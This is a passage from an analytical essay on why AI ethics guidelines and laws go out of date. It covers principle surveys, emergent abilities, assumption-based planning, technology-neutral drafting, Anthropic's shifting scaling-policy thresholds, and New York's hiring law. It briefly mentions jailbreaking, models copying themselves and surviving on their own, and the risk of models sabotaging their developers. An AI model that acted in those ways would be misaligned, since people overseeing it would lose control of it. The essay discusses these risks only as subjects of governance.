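The explanation about mechanisms is the one of the four that best explains why analyses lasted, at least for texts that warn of a danger. It explains less about laws, where the choice of who must act seems to have mattered more. New York put the duties on employers, who can't see inside a model. In the SCHUFA case, the European judges asked which company could explain the credit score, a question that still makes sense when the software changes.

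### Principles too vague to fail

A more cynical explanation is that principles last when they commit nobody to anything, and the surveys of guidelines give this considerable support. Corrêa and colleagues found practical tools for applying the principles in only 2% of their 200 documents. An earlier and smaller review, Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), found technical advice of this kind in 9% of guidelines. Corrêa and colleagues report that some of the documents were no longer than 500 words.

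Authors often used the same word to mean different things. Jobin and colleagues found that authors variously held developers, designers, institutions or "industry" responsible for AI's actions, and that they disagreed about whether to hold the AI itself accountable. Some recommendations also conflicted. Larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but giving people control over their own data lets them refuse to be included.

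The Asilomar AI Principles show that a principle may last without giving much guidance. The Future of Life Institute drew up these 23 principles at a conference in California in January 2017. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) calls many of them vague and inconsistent. One gives people rights over the data they generate but does not mention data that others collect about them. In March 2023 the institute asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, citing the principle that advanced AI could profoundly change life on Earth and that people should plan for it with "commensurate care and resources". A laboratory could claim to honour that principle whether it paused or not. The institute does deserve some credit for taking advanced AI seriously three months after the White House had set it aside.

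Specific advice is more useful than general advice, but it goes out of date sooner. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, by a team at IBM, gives examples from Google's guidelines for designers of AI products. Google advised designers to plan for the people who label the training data, and to design a measure of success that weighs false positives against false negatives. This was sound advice for software that sorts photographs, but a designer who builds on a pre-trained language model may need no labelled data, and the idea of a false positive doesn't apply to a generated poem. The paper proposes six principles as a replacement, of which three reinterpret old concerns and three deal with features of generative AI, such as different answers to the same request.

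Even a loose principle can contain a hidden assumption. An earlier IBM guide, which Corrêa and colleagues quote, told designers to align AI with the values of "your user group", which assumes that the users share values. That was reasonable for hospital software, but the users of a popular chatbot often have conflicting values.

It therefore helps to ask what a surviving recommendation required people to do differently when it was new, and what it requires now. New York's impact ratio required employers to collect and publish figures, and still does. The recommendation that AI should be transparent has survived but requires almost nothing. The European Parliament's register of robots was clear about what it required, but it is useless for language models.

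Vague principles may still do some good. Corrêa and colleagues cite Elizabeth Seger's argument that such principles give people a starting point for discussing rules, and the EU eventually turned the general demand for honesty about machines into a legal duty backed by fines. But according to *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), AI ethics frameworks still rarely contain enough detail to guide the choice of data, the alignment of models or monitoring after release.

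### From the guidelines of 2019 to the papers of 2024

Two surveys, one from before ChatGPT and one from after, give a broader view than the eight cases. Jobin and colleagues collected 84 documents from existing lists, web searches and references, and ended their search on 23 April 2019. They tagged passages by hand and grouped the 1,180 tags that concerned ethics into 11 principles. The 84 documents include the European Parliament's report on robots, the White House report, the malicious-use report and the British principles of robotics.

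For *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, Hagendorff searched for papers published from 2021 onwards. The search produced 1,674 results, or 1,120 without duplicates. After screening these and following up references, he analysed 179 papers and found 378 separate issues, which he grouped into 19 topics and ranked by how much the papers discussed them.

| Subject | Guidelines, out of 84 (2019) | Rank among 19 topics (2024) |
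|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 13th |
| Fairness | 68 | 1st |
| Avoiding harm, or safety | 60 | 2nd |
| Responsibility | 60 | Under "miscellaneous" |
| Privacy | 47 | 5th |
| Sustainability | 14 | 15th |
| Harmful content | No separate principle | 3rd |
| False statements ("hallucinations") | No separate principle | 4th |
| Alignment with human values | No separate principle | 9th |
| Copyright | No separate principle | 17th |

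Most of the old subjects are still on Hagendorff's list. The new ones mostly concern what a model writes, or what people can get it to write, which was hardly a problem when software produced scores. They include "jailbreaking", in which users trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, and damage to human creativity.

The comparison is rough. Institutions wrote the guidelines, while the later texts are mostly academic papers, and academics may write less about accountability because they are not promising to be accountable for anything. A principle can also keep its name and its place near the top of the list while its meaning changes almost completely. In 2019 "harm" usually meant discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury, while much of the later writing on "safety" concerns catastrophes caused by AI at least as capable as people.

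Hagendorff complained that many authors repeated each other's claims about risk without checking the evidence. He traced the claim that language models help people create pathogens to a handful of experiments, which he thought were too weak to support it. A later trial by Hong and colleagues, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), partly supports his view. AI models made no significant difference to whether the 153 novices in the trial completed a core set of laboratory tasks, though newer models are more capable.

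He also found little evidence to support fears of AI cyberattacks. That fairly described the research in early 2024, but anyone who took it as a forecast would have been badly surprised by autumn 2026. He was right that the papers rarely considered AI agents, which many attackers now use.

### Why early warnings had little effect

Critics noticed several of the failures before 2022. In 2016 Hibbard foresaw machines that could hold conversations, and in 2017 Prescott questioned the British group's picture of future robots. In 2020 Hagendorff pointed out that the guidelines barely covered disinformation, election interference and deliberate misuse. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute and others warned the EU about general-purpose models.

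Some of these warnings came too late. By 2020 most of the guidelines were already out, and because they were voluntary, nobody had a duty to revise them. Other warnings offered little that an official could use. Hibbard presented his best prediction as the premise of a horror film, and Prescott criticised the rules without proposing an enforceable replacement.

Corrêa and colleagues suggest another reason, that authors may have preferred problems they had some idea how to solve. Researchers already had methods for explaining a model's decisions, which may be why transparency came up so often, while few documents mentioned truthfulness. This explanation is a guess, but it also fits the AI Act. The Commission knew how to regulate products with an intended purpose, and it would have had to redesign the law to accept the 2021 warning.

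Officials also had good reason to ignore most warnings. In 2017 they were hearing that driverless cars would soon dominate the roads, that 47% of jobs were at risk and that robots might need legal status. The warnings about language models look impressive now because it is easy to separate them from the ones that did not come true.

David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but knows too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Laws can become hard to change in the same way. In August 2021 the EU could easily have redesigned its draft, but ChatGPT did not yet exist to illustrate the problem. By 2023 the problem was obvious, but the negotiators kept the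 old design and added to it.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct later. This works better for hosted AI models, which a company can change quickly, than for dams, motorways or published model weights.

### Nordmann's case against speculation

If people know so little about a technology's effects early on, ethicists might do better to leave the future alone. The philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann came close to this view during an earlier debate about nanotechnology. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticised arguments that begin with a remote possibility and end with an urgent demand. One such argument begins with the reasonable claim that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. The shortened version drops the "if", so that anyone who doubts the research will succeed becomes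 an accomplice to murder.

Nordmann thought that such arguments waste scarce ethical concern on incredible futures while real developments go unexamined. One of his examples was the idea that lawmakers must adapt criminal law to hold intelligent machines responsible. The European Parliament's later debate about electronic persons was a good example of this waste, since it ended before there was any robot to which the status could apply.

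His advice works less well for language technology. In 2007 a machine that passes law exams would have seemed at least as incredible as many of the futures he dismissed. An ethicist who followed his advice in 2016 would probably have studied credit scores and hiring software. That work was worthwhile, but it would have left the ethicist unprepared for chatbots.

Nordmann offers a better test in a footnote on climate change. When people heard that the Netherlands would be under water within decades if warming continued, they asked whether the trend would continue and whether anyone could stop it. Questioning the condition in this way would have improved the White House report's page on general AI.

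### Lazar's technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends looking ahead in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, though he agrees that overall predictions usually fail. Writers in 2001 and 2011 warned that personalised news would trap people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable opinion, but the reality turned out to be much more complicated. In Lazar's view, they assumed the technology would have this effect because it could.

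Lazar proposes that ethicists stay within a "technological horizon", the futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know about present AI and institutions. Within it, they should look for particular hazards and opportunities without trying to predict the overall outcome. For example, they might notice that AI agents will enter an economy in which a few large platforms already have great power, and that agents could concentrate this power further. A company or regulator can act on that without knowing how good agents will become.

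He thinks such work is most needed when progress is fast, products quickly follow research, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people can still influence them. All four conditions apply to AI, though he admits the second is disputed. By 2010, Facebook could put new research on predicting clicks into use for 700 million people within months.

Looking for hazards would have helped in some of the eight cases. The White House council could have asked what a machine that wrote fluently but unreliably might do to people, without first deciding when general AI would arrive. The horizon is a weaker safeguard. Lazar recalls that in mid-2022 people commonly described AI as a patchwork of narrow skills, and that many thought real command of language would require general AI. Anyone who had drawn the horizon then by extending the systems they knew might well have left out ChatGPT, which was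 released a few months later. Most of the writers in the eight cases made this mistake, because their pictures of AI were sensible extensions of robots, classifiers and scoring software.

Lazar now considers even AI that transforms every part of society foreseeable, because he expects it to resemble today's models and come from the same companies. He concedes that reasonable experts disagree.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

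Lazar's main example of foresight that worked is the research on biased algorithms. He thinks these algorithms have done less damage than the research might have led readers to fear, because researchers exposed the bias early, proposed remedies and argued against using the worst systems. He gives no figures for this, and bias persists in hiring software and chatbots.

Face analysis provides better evidence because the same test was run twice. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed people's sex from photographs. It misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but almost no lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage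 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

The difference suggests that the warning caused much of the improvement, though two companies make a small comparison group. Fewer errors on a set of portraits also do not prove that the software did less harm in use. Without Amazon and Kairos for comparison, a sceptic could have concluded from the later figures that the problem had never been serious.

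The same uncertainty affects any attempt to score old predictions. Few people seem to have misused GPT-2, which could mean that OpenAI's delay in releasing it worked, that the model was too weak to be worth misusing, or that researchers couldn't detect the misuse. We can't tell which, because we don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had released the model without delay.

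## Methods for writing guidance that survives capability surprises

Developers can forecast quite well how accurately a large language model will predict text. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), published in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared, explained why this is of little help to anyone writing rules. A model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results lie almost on a straight line, so a company can estimate a larger model's loss before paying to train it. But the line doesn't show whether the model will be able to add, write a program or give dangerous advice.

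GPT-3's arithmetic is a good example of a capability surprise. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version managed 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, managed 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting such jumps to forecasting the weather on a particular day, which is harder than forecasting seasonal averages.

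Some abilities go unnoticed because nobody has tried to use them. AI Dungeon, a text game, used a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-play. This version kept all the abilities of the underlying model, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Later in 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and large ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. They listed 137 examples, according to *Emergence* (2025). In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the sudden jumps in ability might be a "mirage" caused by how researchers score the models' answers.

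A simple calculation shows what they meant. Suppose an answer has four digits and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*⁴:

| Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1% |
| 53% | 8% |
| 95% | 81% |

These are close to GPT-3's scores, although the model's accuracy on individual digits has improved much more steadily. A researcher who had measured accuracy digit by digit would have predicted the ability.

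Du and colleagues defended a version of emergence. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they found that on some tasks performance stays at the level of guessing until a model's loss falls below a certain point, and that smoother scoring doesn't remove this tipping point. The question was still open in late 2026. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the suddenness contested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that abilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its safety assessment.

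People who write rules don't need to wait until researchers settle whether AI abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of how they are measured. Someone who asks a chatbot for a drug dose needs every digit to be right, so for users the ability arrives suddenly, even if a better measure would have shown steady progress. Schaeffer's argument suggests that earlier warnings may be possible, but only if someone identifies the right partial skill to measure beforehand.

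### Assumption-based planning

One way to prepare for surprises is to look for the assumptions that would do the most damage if they failed. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a procedure for this, mainly for the US Army. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) explains that unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Dewar called the assumptions that matter most to a plan "load-bearing".

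Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, sets out five steps. A school that graded essays written at home could have used them in 2021:

1. **List the plan's assumptions.** Pupils write their own essays, and teachers will notice if they don't.
2. **Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable**, meaning that a plausible event could break them. GPT-3 could already write passable paragraphs, so both assumptions were vulnerable.
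3. **Set signposts**, which are signs that an assumption is failing. Each term a teacher marks a few machine-written essays without knowing which they are, and the signpost is the first one to pass.
4. **Plan shaping actions** to help the assumption stay true. Pupils hand in their notes and drafts.
5. **Plan hedging actions** in case it fails anyway. Pupils write one graded essay a term in class.

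This would have taken the school a few hours a term and left it with a tested alternative when ChatGPT appeared, even if no one there had predicted the date. The White House council of 2016 did only part of this. Its milestones were good signposts, but it planned no hedging actions, so no one had to act when models passed two of the three.

Most of the evidence for the method comes from its inventors' experience with clients. *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool* (Dewar, 2009) describes a "relatively narrow niche" for it, testing and improving existing plans. Participants also can't use it to find an assumption whose failure none of them can imagine. AI specialists at a workshop in mid-2022, for example, would probably have judged it safe to assume that a real command of language requires general AI.

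### Technology-neutral rules

Drafters can also try to avoid the assumption by writing a technology-neutral rule, as the EU did when it required providers to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Such a rule can still apply after the products its drafters knew are gone, and companies can't escape it by changing a design.

In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops pointed out that people use the phrase "technology-neutral" for several different aims, and that a rule abstract enough to last may be too vague to follow. He favoured making rules abstract only as far as people can still tell what the law requires. His objection about vagueness has held up well. The EU's rule on automated decisions, for example, left companies unsure for years whether it covered credit scores.

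In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses described four problems that new technology causes for law. It may create a need for new rules, make it uncertain how existing rules apply, make them cover too much or too little, or make them obsolete. Technology-neutral wording helps most with obsolescence. It can make the uncertainty worse, and it may cover technology that the drafters would have excluded had they known about it.

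Paul Ohm objects to technology-neutral laws on democratic grounds in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). A law that names a technology goes out of date, which forces legislators to debate the next one, whereas a neutral law can give the police new powers without any debate. Ohm is persuasive about state powers, but his argument is weaker for rules that protect people from employers or companies. If a hiring law lapses whenever software changes, applicants are unprotected until legislators pass a new one.

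### Reviews, delegated powers, codes and expiry dates

If some assumptions will fail anyway, lawmakers can arrange in advance for someone to correct them. They have four main tools:

| Tool | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | The OECD's 2019 principles required a report within five years, and member countries revised them in 2024 | Reviewers may change nothing |
| Delegated power | The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law | It works only within limits that lawmakers foresaw |
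| Code of practice | The EU's code adds detail to the duties for general-purpose models | Companies can refuse to sign |
| Expiry clause | The US Congress put end dates on several surveillance powers in 2001, renewed them repeatedly and let some lapse in 2020 | Protection can disappear because legislators are busy |

Review dates are the easiest of these methods to adopt. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires a state department to advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. The definitions change only if the legislature acts on that advice. Delegating the power to update a law is faster, but it can also fail if the power is too narrow. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act let the European Commission add high-risk uses only within areas already on the list.

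Expiry clauses suit powers better than protections, for the reason that limits Ohm's argument. A government must justify a surveillance power again to renew it, but a company that dislikes a safety duty can wait for it to expire.

Anthropic has revised its rules faster than any legislature could. It has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and publishes a dated list of the changes. Many of the changes corrected real mistakes. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had finished some tests three days late and left basic techniques out of others. It also replaced a three-month testing cycle that had encouraged rushed work. But a company that can easily change its rules can also loosen them when they become inconvenient.

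### Capability triggers

Anthropic built its policy on capability triggers, rules that take effect when a model is shown to have a specified ability. Such rules don't require a forecast of when a model will be able to help make a biological weapon, as long as someone keeps testing for that ability and has safeguards ready. The company originally promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

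The trigger's first important test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give people significant help with such weapons. It released the model under stricter safeguards, including programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The trigger worked because the company treated its uncertainty about the risk as a reason to act and had the resources for the safeguards.

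By February 2026 the company was less satisfied, writing that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it had supported also gave an ambiguous result, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

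The safeguards for later thresholds were a bigger problem. RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible", and Anthropic thought that if it stopped while others continued, less careful rivals would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic therefore dropped the implied promise to pause and moved its most demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

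Williams and Freund worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they still think honesty is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also say the old policy gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it into enormous expense or a pause. Any trigger has this weakness when the company that judges the test would also have to pay for the response.

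### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic has had particular difficulty defining when AI speeds up AI research dangerously:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own triggers stricter safeguards |
| October 2024 | That ability now only prompts more testing; a new threshold covers AI that significantly advances AI development |
| March 2025 | The new threshold splits into automating a junior researcher's work and dramatically speeding up progress |
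| February 2026 | A single threshold replaces both: two years of progress in one |
| April 2026 | "Progress" means the models' abilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Speeding up research doesn't count if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes |
| November 2026 | Anthropic decides that it has met the threshold |

The wording matters because doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one, which is a bigger change than doubling one year's growth. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the amount of computing and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double speed must also multiply it by 81, not 18.

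Some of the changes look like honest clarification, but the timing of the February change is more awkward. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the junior-researcher threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it dropped that threshold, along with the requirement to argue formally that it had dealt with the risks. It had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which cover some of the same material.

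In November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on current models. That is sensible in principle, since a company that waits for measurements will learn of an acceleration only after it has happened. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them. METR, which saw the unredacted risk report, calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 by mid-July, just short of double. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet met the threshold at that point.

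Crossing it does not stop development. Anthropic plans to record all critical development work, use AI to search those records for threats, do ambitious security research and have outsiders review its reports.

### The biology decision of November 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the company already applies the matching safeguards. The upper one concerns new weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026 and, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, described the change as a clarification.

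Judging whether a model has crossed the upper threshold has become harder with each generation. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same decision about Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

The evidence quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes an exercise with teams of experts. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

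The model saved far more time than its predecessor without producing a workable plan. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major releases, agreed with the decision but asked what score would have changed it. He doubted the method would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

His question has no good answer under the current policy. Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests in October 2024, on the grounds that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or raise false alarms. This is a reasonable lesson, since tests go out of date as quickly as definitions do. But if nobody sets the deciding score beforehand, outsiders can't tell whether a judgment was careful or just convenient. Publishing that score shortly before each round of testing, when the tests are still current, would partly fix this.

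The November decision had smaller consequences than the word "threshold" suggests, because Anthropic already sold the model to the public as Fable 5.2, with strong biology safeguards. It offered the less restricted Mythos version only to organisations that applied for access.

### What California and New York require

Developers' frameworks helped shape California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California gives developers 15 days to report such incidents.

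Both laws use computing power and revenue to decide which developers the main duties cover, but neither sets a capability trigger of its own. Each developer chooses which dangerous abilities to test for and the level at which it acts. California also requires developers to follow their published frameworks and explain important changes. This discourages them from weakening their commitments without saying so, but Anthropic explained its February changes at length and would probably have satisfied such a rule.

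This arrangement is easy to update because no legislature has to define a dangerous level of biological skill. However, a cautious developer may set itself stricter limits than a careless one.

### How much evidence should come first

The problem with triggers is part of a wider dispute about how much evidence governments need before they act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to measure. It notes that tobacco and oil companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more evidence. It recommends that the first rules be designed to produce evidence, and lists 15 goals, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

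On the other side, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, published *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. The serious argument for this view is that rules based on imagined risks may block useful products and then prove hard to repeal. Jack Clark's warning that governments seldom give powers back supports it, as does the fate of the European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons. Twenty academics led by Rishi Bommasani took a middle position in *Science* in 2025, arguing that evidence should guide policy and that policy should also help produce evidence faster.

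The two sides disagree less about rules that collect information than about rules that restrict models. An incident-reporting duty is a light burden, and a legislature can repeal it without much harm if the incidents never come. Blocking a release is a much heavier burden, so it should require stronger evidence. Still, those who favor waiting assume that it will settle the question, and Anthropic's laboratory trial suggests that it may not. If each study describes a model that a newer one has already replaced, officials will always be deciding on incomplete evidence.

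### Redrafting New York's hiring law

New York City's definition of an automated employment decision tool shows how the methods work together. The law covers software whose "simplified output" an employer relies on heavily enough. Assumption-based planning begins with a list:

| Assumption | What depends on it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Software reduces a person to a score, tag or ranking | Which software counts | Chat models write summaries |
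| An employer knows how much weight the output had | Whether the law applies | A recruiter can't unread a summary |
| A tool stays the same for a year | The annual audit | Recruiters change their prompts |
| The person has applied for a job | Who gets protection | Agents search for candidates |
| The employer chose to use a selection tool | Notices to applicants | An office agent rejects applicants while clearing an inbox |

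All five are load-bearing. A technology-neutral redraft could avoid most of them by describing the effect on people:

> An employer uses automated selection when software processes information about identifiable people and its output, in any form, could change whom the employer invites to apply, interviews, hires, promotes or rejects. This is true even if a person makes the final decision or nobody intended the software for this purpose.

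The duties have to change too. The employer would record how many people in each group entered and passed each stage, keep the instructions it gave the software, and publish the impact ratios once a year. The software's provider would have to let auditors test it with applications that differ only in the applicant's name or sex.

| Case | Existing law | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| A chat model summarises 60 applications | Probably not covered | Covered |
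| An agent searches thousands of profiles and invites five people to apply | Not covered | Covered, but the ratios may be impossible to calculate |
| Job seekers' own agents negotiate with an employer's agent | Unclear | Covered only in part |

Under the redraft, it no longer matters whether the chat model's summary counts as a score, and the recruiter no longer has to estimate the summary's influence. The redraft is harder to apply to the agent. It protects the people the agent passed over, but the employer doesn't know their race or sex and may not know how many profiles the agent read. Testing the agent with matched profiles would work better than counting candidates by race and sex.

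The negotiating agents test the rule against a system nobody has built yet, in which every job seeker has an agent that talks to thousands of employers' agents overnight. The redraft applies if the employer's agent ends the talks. But if the job seeker's agent withdraws because it predicts a refusal, the employer has no rejection to record, even though the applicant has still lost the chance. This is the weakest of the three tests because the person who wrote the rule also invented the system, and the real surprise will probably be something else.

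The redraft makes it considerably harder to know which products the law covers. A vendor can often tell from a product's output whether the existing law might apply, but coverage under the redraft depends on what could happen each time someone uses the product. A spam filter can discard an application, a spell-checker can make a candidate look careless, and a calendar program can offer someone only inconvenient times. On a literal reading, all three are automated selection, though few people would want an employer to keep records on its spell-checker.

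The city could publish a list of exempt tools and let each exemption expire after two years unless officials renew it. Employers would get some certainty back, and an outdated exemption would not last forever. But someone would have to maintain the list, and the city has struggled to enforce even the present law.

The existing law is also less certain than it looks, since most of the employers who answered Wright and colleagues had decided that it didn't apply to them. The redraft would stop employers from avoiding the law this way, but it would also cover many more of them. The figures would be useless for the smallest employers. If 30 men and 30 women apply and the employer interviews three people, the impact ratio can only be 0 or 0.5, so even the fairest choice would fall below the 0.8 warning level. Employers would have to combine their figures over many vacancies, and the city should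 probably exempt those that hire only a few people a year.
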